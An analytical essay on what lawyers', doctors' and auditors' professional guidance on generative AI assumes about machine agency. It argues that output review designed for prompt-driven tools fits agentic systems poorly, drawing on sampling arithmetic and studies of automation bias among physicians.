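# What professional guidance on generative AI assumes about machine agency

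## The professional bodies, their guidance, and three meanings of agency

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or other content in response to a prompt, the question or instruction a user types in. Since late 2023 the bodies that oversee lawyers, doctors and auditors have told their members how they may use it. Mostly they have applied existing duties, such as competence, confidentiality and honesty towards a court. They have also mostly assumed that a professional will prompt the system and check its answer before the answer has any effect.

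That picture rests on the assumption that the system is a tool, which does nothing of consequence until a professional prompts it and adopts its output. This tool assumption fitted the chatbots of 2023, but it fits agentic systems less well. These systems, also called agents, are AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps, choosing and taking actions without a person dictating each one. In August 2025 the Supreme Court of California directed the state's bar to consider guidance on agents, and in 2026 bodies in several places wrote some. Whether duties designed around a tool still work for an agent depends on what their drafters assumed. The drafters' identity and authority determine how much this matters to a working professional.

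### Who issues the guidance

Lawyers and doctors can practise without joining the American Bar Association (ABA) or the American Medical Association (AMA), and neither body can take away a licence. The ABA exerts its influence through model texts such as the *Model Rules of Professional Conduct*, which date from 1983 and serve as the pattern for most states' ethics rules. According to Gonzaga Law's *Legal Ethics Research*, a law library guide, the rules bind nobody until a state adopts them.

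State bars are harder to sort, because some regulate lawyers and others have no power to. The State Bar of California licenses lawyers and prosecutes disciplinary cases. *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance* (Mohebbi and Brewer, 2026), a staff report to the bar's trustees, mentions three recent cases over AI misuse and invented authorities in court filings. In New York, the courts license and discipline lawyers, so the New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) are advice from colleagues. They run to 96 pages and include a guideline on agents. Internet For Lawyers' *Ethics Opinions Covering Lawyers’ Use of Generative AI (Artificial Intelligence)* (2026), a running list, covers sixteen states and the District of Columbia, and the issuers vary. In West Virginia the disciplinary board wrote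 the opinion, in New Jersey the courts issued a notice to the bar, and in Pennsylvania two bar associations wrote an opinion jointly.

In American medicine, state medical boards license and discipline doctors. Their common association, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), licenses no one. Its *Public Policy Compendium* describes the federation's policies as a way to guide the boards and encourage consistency among them. A policy like the FSMB's *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) therefore affects a doctor only if a board takes it up and acts on it. The federation also states that the boards can regulate only the physician who uses a tool, not the tool itself.

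The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) is a public regulator that sets auditing standards and supervises audit firms. It wrote its 2026 guidance on AI for the technical teams inside those firms, who build the systems and decide how auditors will use them. The bar committees, by contrast, write mainly for individual lawyers.

### How binding the documents are

The State Bar of California's *Purpose and Function of the Rules of Professional Conduct (Rule 1.0)* (2018) distinguishes between rules, comments and ethics opinions. The rules bind all lawyers, and a wilful violation is a basis for discipline, even if the lawyer never meant to break the rule. The official comments on each rule help lawyers interpret it but cannot by themselves be a basis for discipline. Ethics opinions, in which a committee works through hypothetical conduct, are not binding, though lawyers should consult them.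 North Dakota Courts also distinguish between the authoritative text of a rule and the comment that explains it. But ethics opinions are binding in some jurisdictions and only advisory or persuasive in others, according to Hofstra Law's *Legal Ethics and Professional Responsibility for Lawyers*.

Ignoring a non-binding document still carries risk. California's highest court and its disciplinary court frequently cite the state committee's opinions, according to the State Bar of California's *Ethics Opinions*. Guidance also draws force from the rules it interprets. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses "must" throughout and prints the rules it applies beside each block of instructions. To discipline a lawyer who ignored one of those instructions, the bar would have to show that the conduct broke a rule, such as Rule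 1.1 on competence. The lawyer could respond that the committee had misread Rule 1.1, a defence that would not be available if the instruction were itself a rule.

The British audit guidance works in much the same way. The law firm RPC calls it "non-prescriptive" in *The risks and rewards of AI*. The Financial Reporting Council's accompanying announcement, *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), describes it as codifying good practice and adds that auditors' accountability under the existing standards has not changed. Auditors are bound by those standards, and accountants also have enforceable codes of ethics, the counterpart of California's rules. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants writes one for the whole profession, which can be enforced wherever a national body adopts it and disciplines members under it.

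Less binding documents are quicker to write and replace. California's trustees replaced the 2023 guidance with a new version at one meeting in May 2026. Changes to the comments to the rules have taken longer. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that the committee's proposals went out for public comment in the spring and that a revised set went out again until August. The state's Supreme Court must approve any change to the rules. Carolino (2026), in *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use*, reports that the governor has also signed a law, which no bar committee can withdraw, forbidding lawyers to delegate the practice of law to generative AI from 1 January 2027. But most of what the professions have so far written about agents in particular is in the less binding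 forms, probably as much because these are quicker to produce as because of doubt about the substance.

### From drafting replies to sending them

Suppose a small law firm installs a client intake assistant to help answer emails from people looking for a lawyer. In its first version, a member of staff pastes in an email and asks for a reply. The assistant writes a draft, which has no effect until someone opens it. A lawyer reads the draft, strikes out a sentence that sounds too much like advice, and sends the rest.

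A year later the firm connects the assistant to its mailbox and calendar and gives it a standing goal of finding out what each person needs and booking a first meeting if the case looks suitable. At eleven one night, a woman emails about a car accident. The assistant works out which facts are missing and asks for the date. She replies that the accident happened nearly two years ago, and the assistant asks for the police report and offers a meeting next Thursday. Nobody at the firm prompted any of these steps. If one of the messages wrongly tells her that she has plenty of time left to sue, she reads it before any lawyer does.

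The first version is a generative tool and the second is an agentic system. (The State Bar of California gives client intake as one example of agentic work.) According to the Financial Reporting Council's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), the difference is that an agentic system "has the agency to pursue a goal independently" over multiple steps, possibly with some freedom in how it does so. The language model, the component that reads and writes text, can be the same in both versions. In the second, it also acts as an orchestrator, which means that it interprets the goal, draws up a plan and puts the results together. The agentic system also has other components, which may include connections to email, records or payment systems.

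The assistant in the example gained both the ability to send messages and a choice over what to do next, but a system can have one without the other. An old-fashioned out-of-office reply sends messages without choosing anything. A research agent may run forty searches in an order that nobody specified and then hand over a memo, without changing anything outside the firm. The FRC's definition depends on whether the system chooses what to do. Much of lawyers' concern is about sending, because a message or a court filing is hard to take back.

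Systems also vary in how much they choose. The Financial Reporting Council points out that system designers may fix the whole work programme in advance and leave the orchestrator only to carry it out. An intake assistant that always asks the same five questions and then stops for a lawyer is an agent in a much weaker sense than one that decides what to ask and when to offer a meeting. Calling a product "agentic" therefore gives little information about what it will do unattended.

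### Functional, legal and accountable agency

Engineers and lawyers mean different things by "agent". Functional agency is a system's capacity to pursue a goal and choose steps toward it, whether or not it has a mind or duties. The FRC's definition uses this sense, as does a State Bar of California footnote about a lawyer's duty "to supervise technological agents".

Legal agency is a relation in which one party acts on another's behalf and can bind them, as when a buyer's representative signs a contract and the buyer has to pay. The California guidance comes close to this sense when it warns lawyers not to let a system "act in a representative capacity" without meaningful supervision.

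Accountable agency is the status of someone who can owe duties and be blamed or disciplined for breaking them. The Financial Reporting Council refers to this kind of agency when it writes that "the human auditor is always accountable".

A robot vacuum cleaner has only the functional kind of agency. Its goal is a clean floor. It maps the room, goes round the cat, and returns to its dock when the battery runs low, without anyone steering. But it represents nobody, even if its owner has set it up to reorder filters, because the owner is the one buying them. And nobody holds it responsible if it knocks over a vase.

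The other two meanings of agency can also occur separately. If parents send a ten-year-old to the corner shop to put a loaf on the family's account, they owe for the bread, because the common law generally lets a minor act as an agent. But a court would hold the child responsible for very little.

The second version of the intake assistant has more functional agency than the vacuum cleaner. It lacks legal agency on the traditional view, on which only persons can be agents and software is an instrument of whoever deploys it. But if it sends an email that says "we will take your case", the message comes from the firm, and the woman with the car accident may reasonably rely on it. The firm can therefore be committed even if the software isn't legally its agent. The assistant also lacks accountable agency, because California's rules bind lawyers and it has no licence that could be taken away.

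Distinguishing these meanings resolves some apparent contradictions. Mark Babington, the FRC's executive director of regulatory standards, called AI "a powerful tool" in the announcement of the same guidance that attributes agency to agentic systems. The two statements are compatible because he was talking about who answers for an audit, while the definition describes what the software does. It is hard to dispute that a machine cannot be blamed, but it does not follow that the machine does not act. An assistant that has sent three emails since the office closed has acted. Stating that the professional is responsible for everything does not settle what the system may do between human checks.

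### How to find an unstated assumption

A presupposition is something that must be true for an instruction to make sense. "Shut the window" presupposes that the window is open, though the speaker doesn't say so. Committees seldom state assumptions such as "the system waits", so readers have to infer them from the guidance.

Definitions of generative AI, read on their own, can mislead readers about what the guidance assumes about machine agency. The State Bar of California defines generative AI as creating new content in response to user prompts or inputs, which seems to treat it purely as a tool. Two pages later, the State Bar extends the term to "any current or future computational system that generates outputs, recommendations, or actions".

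The verbs used for the machine are a second clue. In the Financial Reporting Council's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet*, language models "consume, interpret, and generate text", and a generative tool might translate documents for the auditor to review, whereas agentic systems "orchestrate and execute", and an agentic tool can perform audit procedures with human oversight. Verbs are only suggestive, though. The California guidance puts quotation marks around "plan" but not around "pursue goals" when it describes what agents do. The quotation marks may reflect unease about a word that hints at thought, or they may mean nothing.

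The duties in the guidance are the best evidence of what it assumes about machine agency, because a professional has to carry them out. The test is to imagine the machine behaving differently and ask whether the professional could still comply. Suppose a bar tells lawyers to review every reply before it reaches a client. A lawyer using the first intake assistant complies in the ordinary course of work, because someone has to send each draft. A lawyer using the second can comply only if somebody has added a hold that keeps each message back until a person releases it, and the firm must know to ask for one. The duty therefore assumes a system that sends nothing until a person acts.

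This reading has limits. A committee that left agents out in 2023 may have been writing about the products then on sale, so the omission is weak evidence of any view about machines. A duty can also be right even if it rests on an assumption. Reviewing every outgoing message might be the right rule for an intake agent, even if the review takes up most of the time the agent was supposed to save the firm.

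### Main documents, 2023 to 2026

The dates for the Florida opinion of 2024 and for the ABA and Oregon opinions come from Internet For Lawyers.

- **November 2023:** The State Bar of California publishes its first guidance, the first from any lawyer regulator according to the Daily Journal's *Generative AI in legal practice*.
- **January 2024:** The Florida Bar approves Advisory Opinion 24-1 on generative AI.
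- **April 2024:** The FSMB adopts its policy on AI in clinical practice.
- **July 2024:** The ABA issues Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI tools.
- **February 2025:** The Oregon State Bar issues Formal Opinion 2025-205.
- **June 2025:** The FRC publishes *AI in Audit*, the forerunner of its 2026 guidance, according to ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC guidance on generative and agentic AI* (2026).
- **22 August 2025:** The Supreme Court of California directs the State Bar to consider guidance on agentic tools.
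- **30 March 2026:** The Financial Reporting Council publishes its guidance on generative and agentic AI.
- **May 2026:** The State Bar of California replaces its 2023 guidance and adds a section on agents.
- **12 June 2026:** California's ethics committee sends revised comments to six rules out for a second consultation.
- **October 2026:** Carolino reports the signing of California's Senate Bill 574.
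- **31 October 2026:** The New York State Bar Association approves its guidelines.
- **3 December 2026:** Robert (2026), in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*, reports a proposed Florida advisory opinion on AI agents.

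## The machine as something that answers a prompt

ABA Formal Opinion 512, written in July 2024, calls text generators "prediction tools" that have analysed large amounts of digital text and produce a statistically probable output when someone enters a prompt. A lawyer who asks for a letter to the police gets the sort of words that usually follow such a request, fitted to any details the lawyer supplied.

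The committee also said that the tools cannot understand the meaning of the text they generate or evaluate its context, so they may combine accurate pieces of information into a false result. Whether language models understand anything was disputed in 2024 and still is, but the opinion depends only on the weaker claim that a fluent answer can be wrong.

Functional agency does not require understanding. The phrase "when prompted" in the ABA's account rules out such agency, because a system that fits the description does nothing before the prompt arrives and stops once it has produced its output.

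### California's 2023 guidance

The State Bar of California's guidance, published eight months earlier, contained less theory. A marked-up copy attached to Mohebbi and Brewer's report shows the old wording. In 2023 the bar's ethics committee called generative AI "a tool" with wide-ranging application in legal practice. The 2026 drafters replaced "tool" with "subset of artificial intelligence".

The 2023 committee noted that even the people who create these products are unclear about how they work. It also worried that a system that "projects confidence" and sounds human encourages people to trust it too much.

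The committee's guidance covered what lawyers entered into the system and what they did with its answer. Lawyers had to keep confidential client information out of any system without adequate protection, and to anonymise what they did enter. They could use the answer as a starting point, but had to "critically review, validate, and correct both the input and the output". The committee's examples of work a lawyer could charge for were writing prompts and editing outputs. A chatbot produced its answer in a few seconds, so there was no reason to consider billing for that time.

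### Accounting: outputs and reliance

Accountants' bodies chose broader words. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) wrote about technology in general, and IESBA's *Technology-related Revisions to the Code* apply to any technology, including future ones "to the extent possible". The board issued them in April 2023. A year earlier, Australia's ethics standard-setter for accountants had outlined the draft in APESB's *Summary of proposed Technology-related Revisions to the IESBA* (2022). Under the draft, an accountant would consider whether:

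- the accountant can understand the output in its context;
- the technology is established and effective for the purpose;
- someone has properly tested it, if it is new;
- the inputs are appropriate;
- it is reasonable to rely on "the work of others or on the output of technology".

The last item compares a machine's output with a person's work. The comparison covers only the accountant's decision whether to use what they have received, so it need not imply that the machine is a kind of colleague. How the colleague or the software behaved beforehand matters only so far as it affects what the accountant received. Elsewhere in the draft, APESB lists technology that "incorporates expertise or judgments" of the accountant or the accountant's employer. One concern there is a self-review threat, the danger that people go easy on their own work. On this view, any judgement in the machine belongs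 to the humans who put it there.

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) defines "tool" very broadly. Its tax committee adopted new standards in May 2023 that took effect on 1 January 2024, according to AICPA's *Revised Statements on Standards for Tax Services No. 1–4* (2026). Section 1.4 of the standards, as quoted in The Tax Adviser's *Technology and tax standards*, defines a tool as "a resource used in the provision of tax services". Its examples include paper research publications, calculation aids, search engines and artificial intelligence. Members may reasonably rely on a tool if they use professional judgement and care, but they still have to meet their other obligations.

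Because the definition also covers printed tax guides, the duty is written for books and AI alike. A book cannot act while the accountant is out of the room, so such a duty won't address that possibility. The duty in section 1.4 begins when a member relies on the tool. Suppose an AI agent doing tax work notices that a client's file lacks a form and emails the client's bank to ask for it, and the accountant finds out the next morning. It is hard to say when the accountant relied on the agent. One answer is that the accountant relied on it by switching it on, and so had to take care when setting it up. Section 1.4 is compatible with this answer, because under its explanatory text members are expected to take reasonable steps to make sure that a tool suits its purpose. But the text doesn't mention that this might include limiting whom the tool may write to.

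The Tax Adviser article, by contributors from the accounting firm Crowe, seems to treat a chatbot as an awkward fit for the category. Applying section 1.4, it recommends reviewing the chatbot's work like "any work prepared by another individual". It doesn't recommend that for a spreadsheet's standard functions, which it says probably need no detailed review.

### What follows from the definition

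If the system only answers prompts, a fairly tight argument leads from the definition to the duties:

1. The system does nothing until a professional enters a prompt. The first thing that can go wrong is therefore that the professional types in something confidential, which the vendor may store or share.
2. The system turns the prompt into text. This changes nothing outside the software, so there is no conduct to regulate at this point.
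3. The text comes back, and it may be false or biased.
4. The text affects nobody until the professional uses it. A careful check before use can therefore catch any error in it in time.

If all of this is true, a duty to protect what goes in and a duty to check what comes out cover nearly everything that could hurt a client. The documents also expect some preparation from the professional before use. California's 2023 committee wanted lawyers to understand "to a reasonable degree how the technology works", and the IESBA draft addresses testing. But none of these duties governs what the system does between the prompt and the answer.

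| Document | Noun for the system | What the system does | When the drafters expected trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| California guidance (2023) | Tool; product | Uses and may share what lawyers enter; generates responses | When a lawyer enters client information or uses an output |
| ABA Opinion 512 (2024) | Prediction tool | Predicts and generates, but cannot understand or evaluate | When a lawyer enters client information or relies on an output |
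| IESBA revisions (2022 draft) | Technology | Produces output; incorporates human expertise | When an accountant chooses the technology, supplies inputs or uses the output |
| AICPA section 1.4 (2023) | Tool; resource | Supports the member's own understanding | When a member relies on the tool |

In an agent, such as the intake assistant from the earlier example, the same kind of prediction leads to action. Roughly, the firm's software passes the email about the car accident to the language model together with the standing goal. The model predicts text that instructs the mail program to send a question, and the software carries out the instruction. When the woman replies, the software passes her reply to the model as new input, and the model predicts again.

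The ABA's definition fits every pass through this loop, because each time a model receives an input and produces a probable output. But the definition leaves out who supplies the input, in this case the woman who wrote the prompt, and what happens to the output, which the mail program acted on.

Agents create difficulties for each step of the argument. An agent with access to the mailbox and client files fetches what it needs without anyone at the firm typing anything, so the lawyer cannot take care over what to type. California's 2026 guidance accordingly distinguishes the confidentiality risks of an "isolated prompt-based tool" from those of an agent with continuing access to data. An agent's output can also affect someone before a lawyer sees it.

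The steps in the middle of the process also start to matter. Suppose the assistant decides that an inquiry does not look promising and never offers a meeting. The correspondence may contain no false sentences, so a lawyer fulfilling a duty to check text for accuracy would probably miss the mistake, which lies in the system's choice.

### How the wording spread

Some of the resemblance between the lawyers' documents comes from the ABA's model rules, which gave most state committees the same list of duties to start from. The law firm Thompson Hine's *Most Recent ABA Opinion Provides Comprehensive Ethics Guidance on Generative AI Use* notes that the states with opinions had picked "nearly the same exact ethics rules" as the ABA. Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework* lists California, Florida, New Jersey, New York and Pennsylvania among the states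 whose regulators had issued opinions or guidance before the ABA did.

Some of the phrases about machines that regulators of lawyers share come from IBM web pages written for the general public, not from their shared rules. The Florida Bar's Opinion 24-1 took its definition from an IBM page that describes models that learn to give statistically probable outputs when prompted. The ABA's Opinion 512, issued six months later, uses nearly the same words. The State Bar of Arizona's *Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* also cites an IBM page, for a sentence about models that generate "high-quality text, images, and other content".

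Florida's list of authorities also suggests where the concern with inputs and outputs came from. It includes older opinions from Iowa and New York on keeping client files with outside online services, in which lawyers had already worked out how to handle confidential information leaving the office. It also includes *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 federal case in which lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. The committee had precedents for sending out confidential data and for receiving false output, but none for software that takes actions in between.

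Arizona's undated guidance closely follows California's 2023 text. The headings are almost the same and in the same order, and the examples of billable work match word for word. Where California's text says "there is a lack of clarity as to how it works", Arizona's says "even AI developers lack full transparency on its mechanisms". Arizona's guidance also asks for "stringent" security protocols, a word California used in 2023 and softened to "reasonable" in 2026, so it borrowed from the older version.

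The State Bar of Arizona's guidance adds its own opening definition of AI, taken from a federal statute, which covers machines that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". An intake agent easily fits that definition. But the guidance then turns to IBM's narrower sentence about generating content and bases its duties on that. Unlike California's 2026 text, it has no section on agents.

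Mississippi Bar's *Ethics Opinion No. 267* (2024) copies the ABA more directly, though perhaps less than its reputation implies. The state's ethics committee issued it in November, four months after Opinion 512. A critical article, National Law Review's *The American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI* (2026), traces one passage, on when a familiar legal tool may need less checking, word for word to the ABA. It also objects to the advice to "trust but verify", which it attributes to Mississippi alone. The Mississippi Bar limits the opinion strictly to the hypothetical facts put to its committee, which is easy to miss when people quote a general sentence about AI tools.

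Teaching materials spread the wording further. Browning and Brescia's *Use (and Abuse) of Artificial Intelligence in the Practice of Law*, a packet hosted by the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, opens with Opinion 512, followed by opinions from Florida, Texas and New York City. The University of North Carolina's law library calls Opinion 512 "The Paradigm for Generative AI in Legal Practice" in the title of its *ABA Formal Opinion 512* (2025).

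In accounting, the wording spread through formal adoption, which also makes it enforceable. South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA, published its own version in *Technology-related Revisions* (2023), and Singapore's institute, ISCA, consulted on another in *EP 100 Exposure Draft Technology* (2023). The Scottish institute's version took effect on 1 January 2025, according to Chartered Accountants Worldwide's *Technology does not break the Code. But it does test it*.

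### Whether the definition was fair when written

The bar committees can fairly say that they described the products in front of them. The notice for The Florida Bar's *Proposed Advisory Opinion 24-1* begins with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and chatbots of that period did wait for a prompt, answer it and stop. Auto-GPT, a rudimentary agent that a programmer released in March 2023, let a language model set its own next steps, but it often got stuck in loops, and few law firms would have given it access to their email. Rules written for it in 2023 might well have been unnecessary and fitted later agents badly.

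The ABA and the State Bar of California also expected to revise their guidance. The ABA's committee called the tools "a rapidly moving target", as the National Law Review notes, and wrote that their features would change in ways that might be impossible to anticipate. It expected that it and the state committees would update their guidance as particular tools developed. The State Bar of California promised "a living document" in its *Ethics & Technology Resources* and revised the guidance two and a half years later.

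The accounting bodies need a different defence because their wording predates the chatbots. The IESBA draft came out in early 2022. By November 2022, The Tax Adviser's *Proposed AICPA tax standards address new concerns* had printed the AICPA's rule on tools in almost the wording the institute later adopted. The drafters were thinking of tax software, data analytics and whatever might come next, and they chose general words so that the rules would last. In the month ChatGPT came out, IESBA's *Technology Working Group Phase 2 Report* concluded that technology had "not seen a revolutionary turn" that would significantly affect the code's relevance.

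General terms such as "technology" still cover AI agents, but they do not supply a duty that fits them. The Tax Adviser's *Tax ethical standards in data protection and reliance on tools*, from April 2026, still lists artificial intelligence alongside the tax research library. Chartered Accountants Worldwide reports that the IESBA plans no further changes to its code for now and is preparing two guidance publications for late 2026, one of them on AI. The AI guidance may be enough if it explains what using "the output of technology" means when the output is a payment already made or an email already sent.

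Revision can create its own problems, as it did in California. Mohebbi and Brewer's slides for the May 2026 trustees' meeting keep user prompts in the definition of generative AI but define agentic AI as a subset of it that performs tasks "without human prompting". Read literally, these definitions leave the subset empty, because anything in it would have to both respond to prompts and work without them. Counting the agent's original goal as its prompt would remove the contradiction, but the intake assistant received its goal when the firm installed it, perhaps months before the woman with the car accident wrote in. A lawyer could take great care over that instruction and still know nothing about her.

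## Checking each output before relying on it

Most of the professional guidance depends on output review, in which a professional checks what the system has produced before anyone relies on it. A lawyer who cannot foresee who will write to the firm can still check the software's replies. At least one court requires such a check in its rules. An amendment cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) requires verification that the legal authorities in filings "exist and are accurately cited".

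ABA Opinion 512 says that how much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task. Asking a chatbot for ideas may call for less checking than asking it for case law to put in a brief. A tool built for legal work may also need less checking, particularly if the lawyer's past experience with it gives a reasonable basis for trust.

The committee gives the example of a lawyer who needs summaries of many long contracts. The lawyer reads a smaller set, compares those contracts with the tool's summaries and finds the summaries accurate. The lawyer then does not necessarily have to read the rest. The tool would be of little use for this job if the lawyer still had to read every contract.

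National Law Review objects that last week's experience may not predict today's reliability, because vendors keep changing the models and the safeguards around them. *From Process to Evidence*, a paper from July 2026, raises the more basic difficulty that nobody has yet assembled the evidence lawyers would need to decide how far to rely on legal AI. It also argues that legal aid clinics and trial judges should not have to measure its reliability themselves. The lawyer in the contract example is asked to do that kind of measuring on a small scale.

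### What sixty clean summaries prove

The opinion gives no numbers for the contract example, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose there are 2,000 contracts. The lawyer reads 60 of them, picked at random, and finds all 60 summaries accurate.

A sample of 60 summaries with no errors is weak evidence that the tool hardly ever makes a mistake. If the tool got one summary in a hundred wrong, a clean sample of that size would still turn up more than half the time (0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55). At one in fifty, it would turn up about 30% of the time. A clean sample becomes surprising only when the true error rate reaches about 5%, where its probability is just under one in twenty (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046).

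The exact upper limit at 95% confidence is the error rate p that solves (1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05. This is 4.9%, or about 100 faulty summaries in 2,000. The test can't rule out that many, though the real number may be far lower or even zero.

If a sample contains no errors, dividing three by the sample size gives an approximate upper limit on the error rate. To get that limit down to 1%, the lawyer would have to read about 300 contracts, and as many as 20 summaries could still be faulty. Whether 20 is too many depends on the work. A missed renewal date in a minor supply contract may cost little, while a missed clause that lets the main customer walk away could ruin the purchase of a company.

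The calculation also assumes that:

- the lawyer chose the 60 at random, and didn't take the top 60 in the folder, which might all come from one supplier;
- the vendor didn't change the model between the test and the rest of the work;
- the lawyer noticed every error in the 60.

If the lawyer notices only half of the errors, the limit roughly doubles, to nearly 10%, or almost 200 contracts. A lawyer could realistically miss that many, given how professionals respond to plausible wrong answers from a machine.

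A sample like this works because summarising one contract is much like summarising the next. An agent's tasks vary more. If the law firm tested its intake assistant on 60 emails about car accidents, it would learn something about how the assistant handles those emails, but very little about how it would handle an email in Spanish from a tenant whose eviction hearing is tomorrow, or one from somebody who wants to sue an existing client of the firm.

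Spreading the tests across different kinds of inquiry doesn't help much. Sixty tests over twelve kinds allow only five of each, and five clean results are consistent with an error rate of up to 45% for that kind. The firm would also have to guess the twelve kinds in advance. And each step an agent chooses changes the situation it faces next, so the firm would need to sample the sequences of steps an agent might take as well as the emails that might come in.

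### Twenty steps in a row

A contract summary is a single piece of work that is either good enough or not, whereas an agent's run is a series of steps. If each of 20 steps has a 99% chance of being right and errors are independent, the whole run has a 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82% chance of being free of errors. At 95% per step, that chance falls to about 36%.

These percentages are also illustrations, and they rest on the strong assumptions that every step is equally likely to go wrong, that errors at different steps are independent, and that no error is ever corrected.

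Agents repair some of their errors. When a program returns an error message or a search finds nothing, the model tries something else. If an agent fixes half of its mistakes before they matter, a 1% error rate per step becomes an effective rate of 0.5%.

| Each step right | Run free of errors, no repair | Agent repairs half its errors | Agent repairs nine in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 98% | 99% | 99.8% |
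| 99% | 82% | 90% | 98% |
| 95% | 36% | 60% | 90% |

Self-correction makes a very large difference, and anyone who quotes the 36% without mentioning it is exaggerating. But it only helps with steps the agent can undo. The intake assistant can repeat a calendar search, but it can't unsend an email.

The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful. If errors cluster because some cases are hard and most are easy, more runs will be free of errors than the table shows, but the bad runs will contain several each. An early error can also cause later ones. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) warns that when companies embed agents in their business processes, a wrong judgement may become part of a chain of execution, evaluation and re-planning. If the assistant misreads the date of the accident in its first message, every later step may be a sensible response to the wrong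 date.

This matters more to a reviewer than the overall percentage. A lawyer who reads a memo at the end of a 20-step run checks the last step directly, but can check the other nineteen only through what the memo shows of them.

### What has to be true for the check to work

Output review needs three conditions:

- The effect comes after the check.
- The reviewer can see what matters.
- The volume is manageable.

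A chatbot that drafts letters meets all of these conditions without special effort. The contract summariser meets them if the lawyer accepts checking only a sample. An agent that sends messages, files documents or makes payments can fail any of them.

A review that takes place after an agent has acted may be too late. The lawyer can review the intake assistant's late-night emails the next morning and write again to correct a wrong deadline, but by then the woman with the car accident may have stopped looking for a lawyer. A filing is harder to undo because the judge and the other side receive it immediately, and some 2026 bar guidance forbids agents to file on their own. A payment to the wrong account may be unrecoverable within an hour.

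Suppose the firm therefore holds every payment until a person approves it. That person sees a payee, an amount and an account number. If the agent copied the account number from a fraudulent email six steps earlier, nothing on the screen looks wrong.

Legal arguments can have similarly hidden faults. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes tests by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client didn't need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. A reviewer could confirm that every case cited in such a brief exists, but to notice a missing argument, they would have to know the client's case well enough to expect it.

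If the assistant handles 50 inquiries a day in 20 steps each, it takes 1,000 steps a day. At a minute per step, checking them all would take nearly 17 hours. The firm could check only the outgoing messages, which would take much less time, but then nobody would review the decisions in between, such as which inquiries never got an offer of a meeting.

Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) points out that double-checking the output of even ordinary chatbots can use up the hours they save. The same article mentions a March 2026 study of service workers, which found that people skipped the checking mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

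### Doctors and wrong advice

All of this guidance assumes that the human check is reliable when it happens. Psychologists have doubted that since long before chatbots. Automation bias, first described by researchers in aviation, is the tendency to accept a machine's answer with too little scrutiny. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains, in a review of earlier work, that this bias produces two kinds of error, following wrong advice and missing problems the machine did not flag.

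*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial conducted in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. In the trial, 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or ignore them. Half the doctors got the recommendations unaltered, and the other half got recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted the recommendations.

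The doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice contained the planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

Only half of the second group's cases contained errors, so the damage in those cases was probably larger than the average suggests. But the trial had no group of doctors working without AI. A doctor who spotted every planted error and ignored the advice would still have missed the help that the other group received. Some of the gap between the groups may therefore come from missing that help rather than from being misled, and it's impossible to tell from this trial how much.

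Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, got round this by recording what each doctor thought before seeing the AI system's answer. They asked 46 doctors in dermatology, from 21 countries, to answer 16 questions each. For each question, the doctor answered alone, then saw the system's answer with the sources it cited, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. The errors in the system's answers were its own, not planted by the researchers.

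The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of their 736 decisions, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. Only one of the 46 doctors got worse.

The problem arose in 48 decisions where the doctor had initially been right and the system was wrong. When doctors thought none of the cited sources supported the wrong answer, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source did support it, they kept their own in only 8 of 23.

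These are small numbers, and nobody assigned the doctors at random to find a source convincing. Those who were already unsure may have been readier to see support. Still, doctors who checked the sources and found one convincing were more likely to give up a correct answer. This raises doubts about output review, because careful reviewers are supposed to check sources.

The rate of such reversals depends on what one counts. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which medical experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%. They went from right to wrong on an AI system's advice in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. This is a share of all assessments, including those where the advice was fine, so it is not directly comparable with 15 reversals in 23. Counted in the same way, Chanda and colleagues' doctors went from right to wrong in about 3% of assessments.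 In the tumour experiment, time pressure did not make reversals more frequent, though it seemed to increase the error in the resulting estimates.

Uncritical reliance on chatbots may be less of a problem outside the laboratory. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial with real patients, in which researchers compared notes by specialists who had a chatbot's help with notes by those who did not. They found no detectable difference, which they take as strong evidence that the doctors weren't simply adopting what the chatbot wrote. But the test looked for a systematic pattern across the notes, so it would probably have missed an occasional doctor following an occasional bad suggestion.

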